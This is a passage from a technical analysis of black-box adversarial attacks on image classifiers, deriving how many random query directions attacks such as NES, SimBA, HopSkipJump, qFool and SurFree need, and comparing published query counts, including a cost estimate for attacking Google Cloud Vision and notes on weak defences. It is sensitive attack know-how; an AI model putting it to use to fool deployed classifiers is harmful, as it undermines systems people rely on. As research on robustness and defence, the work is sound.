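The input dimension d no longer appears in the formula. Suppose that an image's pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that its distance to the boundary is 0.19% of its norm, the average for GoogLeNet. With d = 150,528, ‖r*‖ is then about 0.37. A budget of τ = 0.01 requires about 1,360 directions, and doubling the budget to 0.02 reduces the number to 340.

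The number of directions can still depend on d through ‖r*‖. For randomly initialised networks, the theoretical distance to the boundary is about the input's length divided by √d. If pixel values keep the same typical size, the input's length grows as √d, so ‖r*‖ and the number of directions stay constant. At the other extreme, suppose we enlarge images by copying each pixel value several times, and the network first averages the copies. The perturbation must then change every copy, so ‖r*‖ grows as √d and the number of directions grows in proportion to d.

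The experiment on food images in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* falls in between. The number of pixels grew 39-fold and the perturbation length about 2.6-fold, so at a fixed τ the number of directions would grow about sevenfold.

### Plain averages of independent directions

Published attacks generally skip the step of making the directions perpendicular. They draw n independent directions u₁, …, u_n from a standard Gaussian distribution and average the products of slope and direction:

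ĝ = [(g·u₁)u₁ + … + (g·u_n)u_n] / n.

The average has the right expected value, since E[ĝ] = g, but it is much too long. A single term has a mean squared length of (d + 2)‖g‖². For the average of n terms, the mean squared length is (n + d + 1)‖g‖²/n. Dividing the expected dot product with g by the two lengths gives a typical cosine of

√(n/(n + d + 1)).

In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) prove a general formula for the mean squared error that remains in estimates of this kind when ĝ is scaled by the best factor. The formula holds for unit-length directions with any distribution. For directions drawn uniformly from the sphere, substituting into this formula gives a squared cosine of n/(n + d − 1), which is practically the same.

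Setting the Gaussian cosine equal to 1/c gives n = (d + 1)/(c² − 1). For c = 10, this is 1,520 directions, only 1% more than if the directions were perpendicular, because a few thousand random directions in 150,528 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For the same reason, the shape of the distribution hardly matters, and *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) reports that the choice of distribution was largely unimportant in practice.

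The difference is large when the budget is tight. For c = 1.1, perpendicular directions require 124,403 slopes, while the plain average requires about 717,000, nearly five times the number of dimensions. An attacker who has measured the slopes can avoid this loss by solving a linear system for the exact projection.

### Signs and greedy steps

Some attacks use only the sign of each slope. With perpendicular unit directions, the attacker adds up the v_i, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its sign. The result has length √m, and its dot product with g is the sum of the absolute slopes. A typical absolute slope is √(2/π)‖g‖/√d, so the cosine is

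√(2m/(πd)),

or about 80% of the value with full slopes. To make up for the loss, the attacker needs π/2 times as many directions, about 57% more.

The same result holds for greedy random search on a flat boundary. The search tries a step of fixed size along a random direction, keeps it if the score moves towards the boundary, and otherwise steps the opposite way, so the total movement is again a sum of directions with the right signs and equal weights.

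*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes a version in which the attacker keeps only the steps that lower the objective. Half of the steps fail to lower it and contribute nothing. The cosine falls to √(m/(πd)), so the attack needs π times as many directions as the full projection.

### Attackers who see only labels

An attacker who sees only the predicted class can obtain the same signs from small steps at the boundary.

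*A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) uses this in a method called qFool. qFool first adds random noise to the image until the label changes, then uses binary search between the original and noisy images to find a point P on the boundary. From P it takes n small random steps, records which side of the boundary each one lands on, and averages the steps with the corresponding signs to estimate a direction. It then moves from the original image along that direction until the label changes.

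If the boundary is flat, the direction measured at P is also correct for the original image, however far away P is. The resulting perturbation has length about √(πd/(2n))‖r*‖. For c = 10 and d = 150,528, this takes 2,364 steps, compared with 1,505 slopes for an attacker who sees the scores. Hiding the scores therefore offers little protection when the boundary is flat.

The binary searches add few queries. A step of length ‖r*‖ in a random direction typically moves the point only ‖r*‖/388 towards or away from the boundary, so P must be closer to the boundary than that. If the search starts with two points on opposite sides of the boundary, each at a distance ‖r*‖ from it, 13 halvings reduce the error to about a tenth of ‖r*‖/388.

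qFool repeats the procedure, with each adversarial image as the starting point for a new estimate. On a perfectly flat boundary, this would waste queries, because the direction is the same at every point and each round discards the signs from earlier rounds. Splitting the queries into four equal rounds would double the length of the final perturbation. The repetition makes sense only because real boundaries bend, and a measurement closer to the original image is more relevant to it.

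*QEBA* (2020) gives a bound for sign-based estimates that covers curved boundaries. For B perpendicular directions in a space of d dimensions, the expected cosine is at most k√(B/d), where k is a constant between 2/π and 1. It is at least the same quantity multiplied by

2(1 − w²)^((d−1)/2) − 1, where w = Lδ/(2‖g‖).

Here δ is the length of each test step and L bounds how fast the gradient changes. On a flat boundary, w = 0 and the two bounds agree, with k close to √(2/π) when d is large. For d = 150,528, the lower bound is useless once w exceeds 0.003. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with the gradient, so a bend of that size can reverse many of the signs.

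### Choosing the single best direction

Instead of combining directions, an attacker could test N of them and keep the one with the steepest slope. This approach is far less effective. The largest of N standard normal draws is about √(2 ln N), so the best direction has a cosine of about √(2 ln N/d) and needs a perturbation of length

√(d/(2 ln N)) · ‖r*‖.

For N = 1,505, the required perturbation is still larger than 100‖r*‖, whereas combining the same measurements reduces it to 10‖r*‖. Without combining them, keeping the perturbation within c‖r*‖ requires N to be about exp(d/(2c²)).

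The table compares the methods for d = 150,528 on a flat boundary.

| Use of the directions | Cosine with the gradient | Directions needed | c = 10 | c = 20 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact projection | √(m/d) | d/c² | 1,505 | 376 | 60 |
| Plain average, Gaussian directions | √(m/(m+d+1)) | (d+1)/(c²−1) | 1,520 | 377 | 60 |
| Signs only, or greedy steps in both directions | √(2m/(πd)) | πd/(2c²) | 2,364 | 591 | 95 |
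| Greedy steps, failures discarded | √(m/(πd)) | πd/c² | 4,729 | 1,182 | 189 |
| Best single direction out of N | √(2 ln N/d) | exp(d/(2c²)) | 10³²⁷ | 10⁸² | 10¹³ |

The last row is a rough approximation. For c = 50, the exact tail of the normal distribution gives about 10¹⁴ directions. The method is infeasible with either number, even though combining 60 random directions achieves the same result.

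### Fresh directions or one fixed subspace

Most attacks take many steps and draw new directions for each one. Suppose an attack takes T steps of equal length, each along the projection of the gradient onto k new directions. In high dimension the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the total perturbation is √T times as long as a single step, while the progress towards the boundary is T times as large. The overall cosine is therefore √T times that of one step, or about √(Tk/d).

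Only the total number of directions matters, so the attacker can use 1,505 of them in one large step or in many small ones. There is a small exception when k is very low, because steps of equal length don't account for how steep the slope was. This requires π/2 times as many directions at k = 1, but only about 5% more at k = 10. Making each step proportional to its measured slope avoids the increase. *AutoZOOM* (2018) uses one direction per step until it first succeeds, then switches to several to reduce the perturbation. On a flat boundary, using one direction at a time is no less efficient than making a more careful estimate.

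An attacker who searches a fixed k-dimensional subspace cannot make the perturbation shorter than about √(d/k)‖r*‖, however many steps they take, because at best they learn the gradient's whole projection onto that subspace. A formula by Cheng and colleagues describes how a plain average approaches this limit: for n independent directions inside a subspace with alignment a, the squared cosine is a²n/(k + n − 1). With 1,505 independent draws from a random subspace of 1,505 dimensions, the squared cosine is about 0.005, so the perturbation is about 14‖r*‖ long. The same number of draws from the whole space gives a length of 10‖r*‖.

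Attacks that enforce their budget at every step can also lose earlier progress. When a step pushes the perturbation past the limit ε, the attack scales it back, which shrinks the contribution of all previous directions. For steps of length η much shorter than ε, the cosine levels off at about 2ε/η times that of a single step. With steps a tenth of the budget, an attack therefore never gains more than it would from about 400 directions. To benefit from all of 1,505 directions used one at a time, it needs steps shorter than about a nineteenth of the budget.

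### Limits on the largest pixel change

Many attacks limit the largest change to any pixel value instead of the perturbation's Euclidean length. The attacker still estimates the gradient from random directions, but then raises or lowers every pixel value by the full amount allowed, depending on the sign of the estimate for that pixel.

If the estimate has a small cosine a with the true gradient, these signs achieve at least about 0.8a of the score change that perfectly known signs would. The share is lowest when all the gradient's entries have the same size, and it is about a when the entries look like normal draws. The attacker therefore needs about d/c² directions for normal-looking entries and π/2 times as many for entries of equal size. Here c is the ratio of the largest allowed change to the smallest change that suffices for a fully informed attacker.

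In one experiment, *Prior Convictions* (2018) sets a chosen percentage of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest at random, then takes a single attack step along them. An attacker who knows a random 10% of the signs and guesses the others gets 55% of all signs right and achieves about 10% of the full score change, which corresponds to c = 10. When the gradient's entries have equal sizes, using 2,364 random directions also gets about 55% of the signs right.

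Measuring slopes one coordinate at a time would take many more measurements than using random directions. An attacker who knows the slopes for only m coordinates, and leaves the others unchanged, needs m = d/c, or about 15,053 for c = 10. Each measurement along a dense random direction combines information about every pixel, which helps because even a slight tendency towards the right signs adds up over 150,528 coordinates.

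### From directions to queries

For c = 10 and d = 150,528, the attacker needs 1,506 queries with one-sided differences (m + 1) or 3,010 with two-sided differences (2m), plus one more query to confirm that the label has changed. One-sided differences are exact when the boundary is flat and the score is linear.

Greedy search uses one query per direction if it discards failures. If it instead steps the opposite way after a failure and checks the new score, it uses about 1.5 queries per direction, because half of the first attempts fail. For c = 10, the total is then about 3,550 queries, compared with 4,729 when it discards failures.

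*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) attacks text-recognition systems with large document images. It uses q random directions per step instead of measuring every coordinate, and notes that the number of queries per step, 2q, does not depend on d. For a fixed q, however, the step aligns less closely with the gradient as the image gets larger. At d = 150,528, a step based on 100 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.026 with the gradient. The total number of queries is independent of d only if the perturbation budget grows with the image and ‖r*‖ does not.

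### Why general convergence bounds are so much larger

Optimisation theory has long studied methods that use function values instead of gradients, which it calls zeroth-order methods. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, analysed a simple one that draws a Gaussian direction, measures the slope along it and takes a step proportional to the slope. For a smooth convex function of n variables, this method comes within an error e of the minimum in a number of steps of order

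n L R² / e,

where L bounds how fast the gradient changes and R is the distance from the starting point to the minimiser. Gradient descent has the same bound without the factor n. The later article by Nesterov and Spokoiny, *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, summarises the result as "at most n times more iterations" than standard gradient methods.

*Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) covers functions that need not be convex, which is closer to the situation with neural networks. Finding a nearly stationary point, where the expected squared length of the gradient is at most e, takes on the order of n/e steps with exact function values and n/e² with noisy ones.

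Applied directly to images, the factor of n means that an attack that takes ten steps with full gradient access would need about 1.5 million without it. The estimate d/c² gives 1,505 directions for c = 10. Both figures can be correct because they concern different tasks.

The factor of n comes from movement at right angles to the gradient. Nesterov proves that the slope along a random Gaussian direction, multiplied by that direction, has a mean squared length of at most (n + 4)‖g‖². Its root-mean-square length is therefore up to √(n + 4) times the gradient's length, and almost all of it is at right angles to the gradient. On a curved function, moving sideways by a distance s can raise the value by as much as Ls²/2. To limit this increase, the method uses a step size of 1/(4(n + 4)L), smaller than the usual 1/L by a factor of about 4n.

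This slowdown occurs in practice on some functions. In Nesterov's test on a smooth convex function, gradient descent needed 7,654 steps to reach the highest accuracy, while the random method needed an average of about 31,055 blocks of n steps. The extra factor of four matches the smaller step size.

An attacker has an easier task, since crossing the boundary requires only that the score fall from f(x) to zero. If the gradient keeps roughly the same length along the way, a random step with the best step size reduces the score by an average of ‖g‖²/(2L(d + 2)). The required reduction is about ‖g‖‖r*‖, so the attacker needs about

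2(d + 2) · L‖r*‖/‖g‖

steps. The input dimension is still there, but it now multiplies L‖r*‖/‖g‖, which is roughly the curvature of the boundary times its distance. The CIFAR-10 measurements of β suggested a radius of curvature of around 750‖r*‖. With that value, and d = 150,528, the formula gives about 400 steps. The gradient changes by at most about 5% of its length over the total distance covered, so the assumption is reasonable.

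Reaching a nearly stationary point is much harder. Without noise, Ghadimi and Lan's bound is 24(n + 4)L times the difference between the starting value and the minimum, divided by e. Suppose the attacker wants to reduce the gradient to a tenth of its initial length, and the minimum is no lower than the value at the boundary. For the same curvature, the bound is then about 480,000 steps, or 1,200 times as many as it takes to cross the boundary. The actual number of steps for a particular network may be lower, because the bound has to hold for every function with the same L.

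None of these bounds limits the length of the perturbation. If the boundary is flat and the length is unlimited, a single random direction is enough to cross it, typically at a distance of several hundred times ‖r*‖. More directions are needed when the length is limited. If the perturbation can be at most c‖r*‖ long, the attacker needs d/c² directions. At c = 1, the attacker needs all d directions because the perturbation has to match the exact gradient.

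### Curvature and large budgets

A boundary that bends away from the input increases the number of directions. For a ball-shaped target of curvature κ much smaller than 1/‖r*‖, a perturbation of length c‖r*‖ reaches the boundary if the alignment is at least 1/c + cκ‖r*‖/2, so

m ≈ (d/c²) · (1 + c²κ‖r*‖/2)².

With a radius of 750‖r*‖ and d = 150,528, the number of directions rises from the flat-boundary estimate of 1,505 to about 1,710 for c = 10, and from 376 to about 600 for c = 20. It reaches a minimum of about 400 at c = 39, and a larger budget does not reduce it further. The flat-boundary estimate becomes less accurate as c grows, and for c = 50 its value of 60 directions would be too low by a factor of nearly seven.

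This minimum equals the number of steps derived from the smoothness bound, because both describe the point at which sideways movement cancels the progress. The example assumes that the boundary bends equally in all directions. Boundaries that bend sharply in only a few directions follow the flat estimate more closely, provided the attack uses many more directions than that.

Label-only attacks depend on the boundary being flat over longer distances, because random noise first meets it far from the original image. Liu and colleagues note that this assumption fails when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. In that case, they start from an image of the desired class, which can be very far away, and follow the boundary back towards the original image, repeatedly estimating the boundary's direction.

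Curvature also limits how long the test steps can be. With a radius of 750‖r*‖, the lower bound in *QEBA* guarantees 90% of the flat-boundary cosine only for steps shorter than about 1.2‖r*‖, and guarantees nothing beyond 4.5‖r*‖.

### Noisy and rounded scores

Moving in a random direction changes the score so little that small errors matter. A step of length h changes it by about f(x) · h/(‖r*‖√d), which is 0.26% of the gap between the two classes when h = ‖r*‖.

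Suppose that each measured slope contains an independent error with a standard deviation of ρ times the typical slope. The errors lengthen the estimate without adding to its expected progress, so the cosine falls by a factor of √(1 + ρ²), and

m ≈ (1 + ρ²) d/c².

If the noise in the slope estimates is as large as the slopes, the attacker needs twice as many search directions, and if it is three times as large, ten times as many. The defence in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* uses this effect by adding random noise that disturbs the attacker's comparisons. The attacker can respond with longer steps, because doubling the step length h halves the noise-to-slope ratio ρ.

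Rounding has a similar effect. If the gap between two probabilities is 0.8 and the service rounds to two decimals, a step of length ‖r*‖ changes the output by about 0.002, so most measured differences are zero. With two-sided differences and h = 10‖r*‖, the change is about 0.04. If the rounding errors behave like independent noise, the attacker then needs only about 1% more directions than without rounding. Such long steps require the score to be nearly linear over 10‖r*‖, but for c = 10 the attack already relies on a flat boundary at that distance.

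In Ghadimi and Lan's method, the two function values in each difference share the same random disturbance, so much of it cancels. Their noisy bound therefore does not describe a service that adds independent noise to every answer, where an attacker gets no such cancellation.

### Tight budgets and distant boundaries

As c approaches 1, the number of directions the attacker needs approaches the full input dimension. At c = 2 the attacker needs 37,632 directions, a quarter of the input dimension, and below c = 1 no perturbation within the budget reaches the boundary.

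With a fixed budget, the number of directions grows with the square of ‖r*‖. A network whose boundary is twice as far away requires four times as many, so training that increases ‖r*‖ makes the search require more directions even when the boundary can still be reached within the budget. The same rule applies across images on one network, so an image three times as far from the boundary as the median image requires nine times as many directions. The average number over a dataset therefore depends heavily on its most robust images and can be much larger than the median. On flat boundaries, m directions are enough for roughly those images with ‖r*‖ below τ√m, so the distribution of distances determines how the success rate rises with the number of queries.

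## Query counts of attacks that search along random directions

Published attacks on ImageNet classifiers typically need a few hundred to a few thousand random directions, out of 150,000 or more dimensions, to change a label. This is the order of magnitude that d/c² predicts. A closer comparison is harder because papers usually report queries instead of directions and seldom give ‖r*‖ for the attacked network.

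### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas and colleagues estimate the gradient with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general optimisation method that samples points around the current one. At each step, the attack averages gradient estimates from two-sided differences along 25 Gaussian directions. It then moves every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.01 according to the sign of the average. Finally, it clips any value that has moved more than 0.05 from the original and draws new directions for the next step.

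The attacker had to make Inception-v3, which has input dimension d = 268,203, output a particular wrong label chosen at random. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. That median corresponds to 231 steps and 5,775 directions, which is about 2% of d.

Predicting the number of directions requires the smallest change per pixel value that produces a chosen label. Chen and colleagues quote 0.01 for an ImageNet attack with full access to the network, which gives c = 5. The estimate is then about 10,700 directions if the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed and 16,900 if they all have the same size, or two to three times the reported number. This gap is weak evidence against the theory because the quoted value is rounded and an upper estimate, and a true minimum of 0.0073 would remove the gap in the normal case.

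### How poor can a gradient estimate be?

*Prior Convictions* tested 1,000 ImageNet images with a single-step attack that changed each pixel value by 0.05. Getting the gradient's sign right for a random 20% of coordinates was enough to make the network misclassify more than 60% of the images. The network may have misclassified some of these before the attack, since the images were a random sample.

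On a flat boundary, such a step is about as effective as a step of size 0.01 with every sign correct. To match it with a single gradient estimate, an attacker on Inception-v3 would again need 10,700 to 16,900 random directions. With 25 directions, the cosine between the NES estimate and the gradient is only about 0.01, but the attack succeeds because the small gains from hundreds of steps add up.

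*Prior Convictions* also correctly argues that NES is nearly optimal without prior knowledge of the gradient, but its Theorem 1 is too loose to show this for 100 queries and d = 300,000. The theorem compares NES with least squares, which computes the exact projection onto the span of the directions, by bounding the difference between the two estimates' dot products with the gradient g. The paper evaluates the bound as 1.25‖g‖², but both dot products are only about 0.0003‖g‖². The conclusion holds because the cosine formulas for the exact projection and the plain average nearly agree when m is much smaller than d.

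For attacks that accept any wrong label, the paper gives these results for NES, with a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Network | Average queries, Euclidean limit | Failures | Average queries, limit per pixel value | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2,938 | 34.4% | 1,735 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,193 | 10.1% | 1,397 | 10.4% |
| VGG16 | 1,244 | 11.6% | 764 | 10.5% |

The averages cover only successful attacks, so they leave out the most robust images. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries would raise the first figure for Inception-v3 from 2,938 to about 5,400. ResNet-50 and VGG16 normally take images of the same size, yet their averages differ by a factor of 1.8, so input dimension alone is a poor predictor of how many queries an attack needs.

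The paper then tested a version of the attack that carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next. On the Inception-v3 images that NES had attacked successfully, this reduced the average from 2,938 to 2,421 queries under the Euclidean limit and from 1,735 to 1,214 under the limit per pixel value. Carrying the estimate over helps little when the boundary is flat, because the perturbation already contains every earlier step. The saving is larger under the limit per pixel value, where taking signs and clipping discard some of that information.

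Gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and they remained clearly correlated for steps of length 4, a typical limit on the length of the whole perturbation. This is some evidence that measurements made at one point stay useful over the distance an attack covers.

### SimBA and the figure of 1,665

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, a greedy search that tries to lower the probability of the correct class. It takes steps of length 0.2 along directions from a fixed set of perpendicular unit vectors, never uses the same direction twice, and skips a direction if a step either way fails to lower that probability. In the basic version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel, so T successful steps change T coordinates and produce a perturbation of length 0.2√T.

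On ResNet-50, with d = 150,528, SimBA changed the label of 98.6% of 1,000 correctly classified images, with perturbations of average length 3.98. The original table lists an average of 1,665 queries and a median of 944. Dohmatob and colleagues cite this result as evidence for low-dimensional attacks, but they mistake the average number of queries for a minimum number of coordinates when they write that SimBA "perturbs as few as 1665 random coordinates".

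The number of changed coordinates is smaller. If every perturbation had a length of 3.98, each would change (3.98/0.2)² = 396 coordinates. Because lengths vary from image to image, the average number must be somewhat higher. Guo and colleagues report 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, so 1,665 queries allow at most about 1,190 changes. The average is therefore between roughly 400 and 1,190 coordinates, or 0.3% to 0.8% of the input. It is probably nearer the lower end, because 1,190 changes would produce a perturbation with a length of about 6.9. The correction strengthens the argument of Dohmatob and colleagues, since SimBA works with even fewer coordinates than they claimed.

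These limits assume that every step is full length. If the software shortened steps that would leave the permitted pixel range, the lower limit would understate the number of changed coordinates.

### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen and colleagues, finds a boundary point by adding random noise and estimates a direction from the labels of small test steps, as qFool does. Round t uses 100√t test steps, in directions drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. The attack moves along the estimated direction, halving the step until the new point has a wrong label, then returns to the boundary by binary search towards the original image. Unlike qFool, it continues from the current adversarial image, so the perturbation retains part of every earlier estimate.

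The test steps are 1/d of the current distance to the original image, so the binary search must place the point closer to the boundary than that. For d = 150,528, this takes about 26 halvings per round. The first 1,000 queries cover about five rounds, with roughly 840 test steps and 130 queries for binary search. Later rounds have more test steps, so the share of queries used for binary search falls to about 5% by 20,000 queries.

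Chen and colleagues measured the median length of the perturbation for 100 ImageNet images on ResNet-50.

| Queries | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

For a flat boundary, an attacker with n signs from independent directions can reach a length of about

‖r*‖ √(1 + πd/(2n)),

which is 15.4‖r*‖, 6.9‖r*‖ and 3.6‖r*‖ for the three rows. The length should therefore fall by a factor of 2.2 and then 1.9, but for attacks that accept any wrong label it fell by 4.2 and 2.7. One likely reason is that early perturbations still contain much of the noise the attack started from. Curvature may contribute too, since the first estimates come from points far from the image. An attack that needs a chosen label has a worse start, because it begins at an unrelated image of that class.

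### A worked comparison for ResNet-50

The SimBA results don't include ‖r*‖, but the HopSkipJump results can supply it because they concern the same type of network and the same input dimension. The simplest choice is HopSkipJump's median length of 0.84 after 20,000 queries. Dividing SimBA's average length of 3.98 by this value gives c = 4.7. Since SimBA uses only the sign of each slope, the predicted number of coordinates is πd/(2c²), or about 10,500, which is at least nine times the number SimBA actually used.

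The main problem is the value of ‖r*‖. Chen and colleagues note that their attack had not converged on ImageNet even after 25,000 queries, so 0.84 is an upper limit on the median distance. By the flat-boundary formula, the attack could have come no closer than about 3.6‖r*‖ with 20,000 signs, so the median ‖r*‖ is at most about 0.235. The DeepFool average for GoogLeNet, about 0.37 under the earlier assumption about pixel values, lies between 0.235 and 0.84.

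| Value used for ‖r*‖ | c | Coordinates predicted for SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84, HopSkipJump's median as reported | 4.7 | 10,500 |
| 0.37, GoogLeNet's average | 10.8 | 2,040 |
| 0.235, HopSkipJump's median corrected for its limited queries | 17 | 820 |

Only the last prediction falls within the range of 400 to 1,190 derived from SimBA's results. Because the correction assumes a flat boundary, this agreement shows that the two attacks are consistent with each other and with the theory, but it is not an independent test. The table also shows that d/c² is sensitive to errors in ‖r*‖, since an error of a factor of 3.6 changes the prediction almost thirteenfold.

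There is a less sensitive way to make the comparison. SimBA has no fixed budget and stops as soon as the label changes, so both the number of steps and the final length follow from ‖r*‖ and the step size η. Each successful step lowers the score by η times the absolute slope, which averages η√(2/(πd))‖g‖. The total reduction must be ‖g‖‖r*‖, so the attack needs

T = √(πd/2) · ‖r*‖ / η

successful steps and ends with a perturbation of length η√T. T is now proportional to ‖r*‖ instead of its square. With η = 0.2, the formula gives these predictions:

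| Test | ‖r*‖ | Predicted coordinates | Predicted length | Reported average length | Reported average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 0.235 | 570 | 4.8 | 3.98 | 1,665 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 0.96 | 2,330 | 9.7 | 9.53 | 7,899 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 0.21 | 73 | 1.7 | 2.04 | 322 |

Chen and colleagues quote the value of 0.96 for a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, probably on a different ImageNet network. The value of 0.21 is HopSkipJump's median on CIFAR-10 after 20,000 queries. The predicted lengths are all within about 20% of the reported ones. Agreement this close must be partly luck, because the data mix different networks and combine medians with averages, but the same formula works for inputs of 3,072 and 150,528 dimensions.

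The formula is less accurate for query counts. At 1.5 queries per changed coordinate, it predicts about 860, 3,500 and 110 queries, but the reported averages are two to three times higher. The choice of directions explains part of this gap. In plots by Guo and colleagues, only 73% of randomly picked pixel directions lowered the probability when the attacker added or subtracted them. Each of the others uses two queries and changes nothing. A uniformly random direction mixes all the pixels, so one irrelevant pixel is much less likely to give it a slope near zero.

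A few robust images also raise the average because they take many more queries than the rest. In the first test, the average was 1,665 queries, but the median was 944, close to the predicted 860.

NES on ResNet-50 offers another check. Under the Euclidean limit, *Prior Convictions* used 10 queries (five pairs) per step and steps of length 0.3. With ‖r*‖ = 0.235, crossing a flat boundary would take about 136 steps, or 1,360 queries, and the perturbation would have length 3.5. The reported average was 2,193 queries, which is higher than this estimate, again as one would expect when comparing a typical image with an average over a skewed distribution.

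### Settings matter as much as geometry

Guo and colleagues also ran NES on ResNet-50 with its default settings. The attack needed an average of 28,174 queries, with a success rate of 85.4% and an average perturbation length of 8.27. *Prior Convictions* chose the settings for NES by a systematic search and reported 2,193 queries with a success rate of 89.9%. The experiments had different query limits, but a thirteenfold difference in queries for nominally the same attack is larger than most of the discrepancies between theory and experiment above.

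The choice of method also determines how many more queries an attacker needs when the service hides its scores. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the median rose from 11,550 queries to 2.7 million when the attacker saw only the label. Their label-only attack replaced the missing score with the share of noisy copies of the image that kept the desired label, so estimating each slope took many queries.

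HopSkipJump gets a sign from each query rather than a score. Interpolation between its results at 1,000 and 5,000 queries gives an estimate of about 2,700 queries to reach SimBA's average perturbation length of 3.98 on ResNet-50. That is 1.6 times SimBA's average number of queries and 2.9 times its median, so hiding the scores seems to offer only modest protection against a well-designed attack that accepts any wrong label.

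### SurFree's geometry

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) proposed *SurFree*, a label-only attack that doesn't estimate the gradient. It starts from a boundary point at distance ℓ from the original image x, in direction u. It then draws a random direction v perpendicular to u and searches only the plane through x that contains both directions.

If the boundary is flat, it crosses this plane in a straight line. The attacker doesn't know how the line is tilted, but the point on it closest to x always lies on the circle whose diameter runs from x to the current boundary point, because the segment from x to the closest point meets the line at a right angle. The attacker therefore only needs to search along this circle.

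A point on the circle at angle θ from u is at distance ℓ cos θ from x. If the closest boundary point is at angle ψ, points on that side are misclassified at angles below ψ and have the original label above it. Binary search can therefore find ψ, and the perturbation shrinks from ℓ to ℓ cos ψ. The attack then draws a new direction, perpendicular to the previous ones, and repeats the search.

Maho and colleagues prove that, on a flat boundary, SurFree ends at r* once it has used every direction. Before that, its progress follows the square-root law. After k random directions, the current point is the closest boundary point within the span of those directions and the first u. If u came from random noise, this span is a random subspace of k + 1 dimensions, so the distance is about √(d/(k+1))‖r*‖. SurFree therefore finds the semi-random noise of a growing subspace, and needs about d/c² directions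 to reach a distance of c‖r*‖.

For each direction, SurFree uses up to six queries to find a point with a wrong label and up to ten more for binary search. An attack that uses only signs needs 57% more directions but only one query per direction, so on a flat boundary it should need far fewer queries in total.

The experiments show the opposite for small numbers of queries. On 350 ImageNet images and a ResNet18 network, the share of perturbations no longer than 10 was as follows:

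| Queries | SurFree | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 73% | 40% |

By 10,000 queries the gap had narrowed, with average perturbation lengths of 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for HopSkipJump, while *QEBA* had moved ahead with the shortest average, 2.09.

Part of SurFree's lead comes from the type of direction. In this comparison it used patterns of mostly low spatial frequency, while HopSkipJump used uniformly random directions. After 1,000 queries, SurFree's average perturbation length was 10.22 with these patterns and 17.20 with directions drawn over all pixels. This can't be the whole explanation, because SurFree also led on MNIST for about the first 5,000 queries without restricting its directions. Maho and colleagues point to the queries that other attacks use to estimate a gradient, during which the perturbation doesn't get shorter.

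The version with pixel directions also improved more slowly than the square-root law suggests. Its average perturbation length fell from 27.23 at 100 queries to 17.20 at 1,000, a factor of 1.6, whereas a constant number of queries per direction would give a factor of 3.2. This may be because the search first tries angles of 30, 20 and 10 degrees on either side, while on a flat boundary the best angle after 100 directions is typically only about 4 degrees. The attack rejects most directions until it has reduced its test angles, by 2% after each failure.

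These results also differ from those first reported for HopSkipJump. Chen and colleagues found that half of their perturbations had a length of 9.75 or less after 1,000 queries, whereas 23% of the perturbations here were shorter than 10. The two experiments used different networks, images and starting points.

### Commercial services and later attacks

Guo and colleagues tried SimBA on Google's Cloud Vision service with 50 images, aiming to remove the top three labels from each. They succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries. At their quoted price of $1.50 per thousand, 5,000 queries cost $7.50. According to Chen and colleagues, the service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so its rate limit would hardly have slowed such an attack.

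All these query counts date from 2018 to 2020, but the methods are still in use. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes SimBA as a strong baseline among black-box attacks. *DP-TRAE* (2025) builds on SimBA's random steps but changes blocks of neighbouring pixels together, because single-pixel steps take too many queries. Searches found no query counts from 2025 or 2026 for uniformly random directions on ImageNet networks, with or without adversarial training.

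### Adversarially trained networks

The available evidence on adversarial training comes from MNIST. Chen and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with a limit of 0.3 on the change to any pixel value. HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11% of the images with 50,000 queries, and a white-box attack succeeded on 7.4%. The failures are unlikely to be due to too few queries, since 50,000 is about 64 for each of the 784 input dimensions. For most images the boundary was probably beyond the limit, so c was below 1 and no number of random directions would have helped.

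Another defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, which makes gradients less useful to white-box attackers. Against a distilled network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of the images with 1,000 queries under the same limit. A defence can obscure the gradient without moving the decision boundary, and an attack that only compares labels on either side of the boundary is largely unaffected.

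For a robust ImageNet network whose boundary is still within reach, the number of directions an attack needs depends on whether the attacker fixes the step size or the total length of the perturbation. Suppose that adversarial training increases ‖r*‖ tenfold, from 0.235 to 2.35. If SimBA keeps its step size of 0.2, the flat-boundary formula predicts ten times as many changed coordinates, about 5,700, and a perturbation of length 15 instead of 4.8. If the attacker instead fixes the length at 3.98, the budget ratio is 1.7 and the attack must change about 82,000 coordinates, more than half of the input.

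## Random subspaces compared with chosen ones

The estimate of d/c² directions applies to an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient before the first query. But gradients at different images, and even in different networks, share features, and an attacker can choose a subspace that exploits them. A random subspace has no such advantage because its orientation is unrelated to the network.

### Shared directions don't help a random subspace

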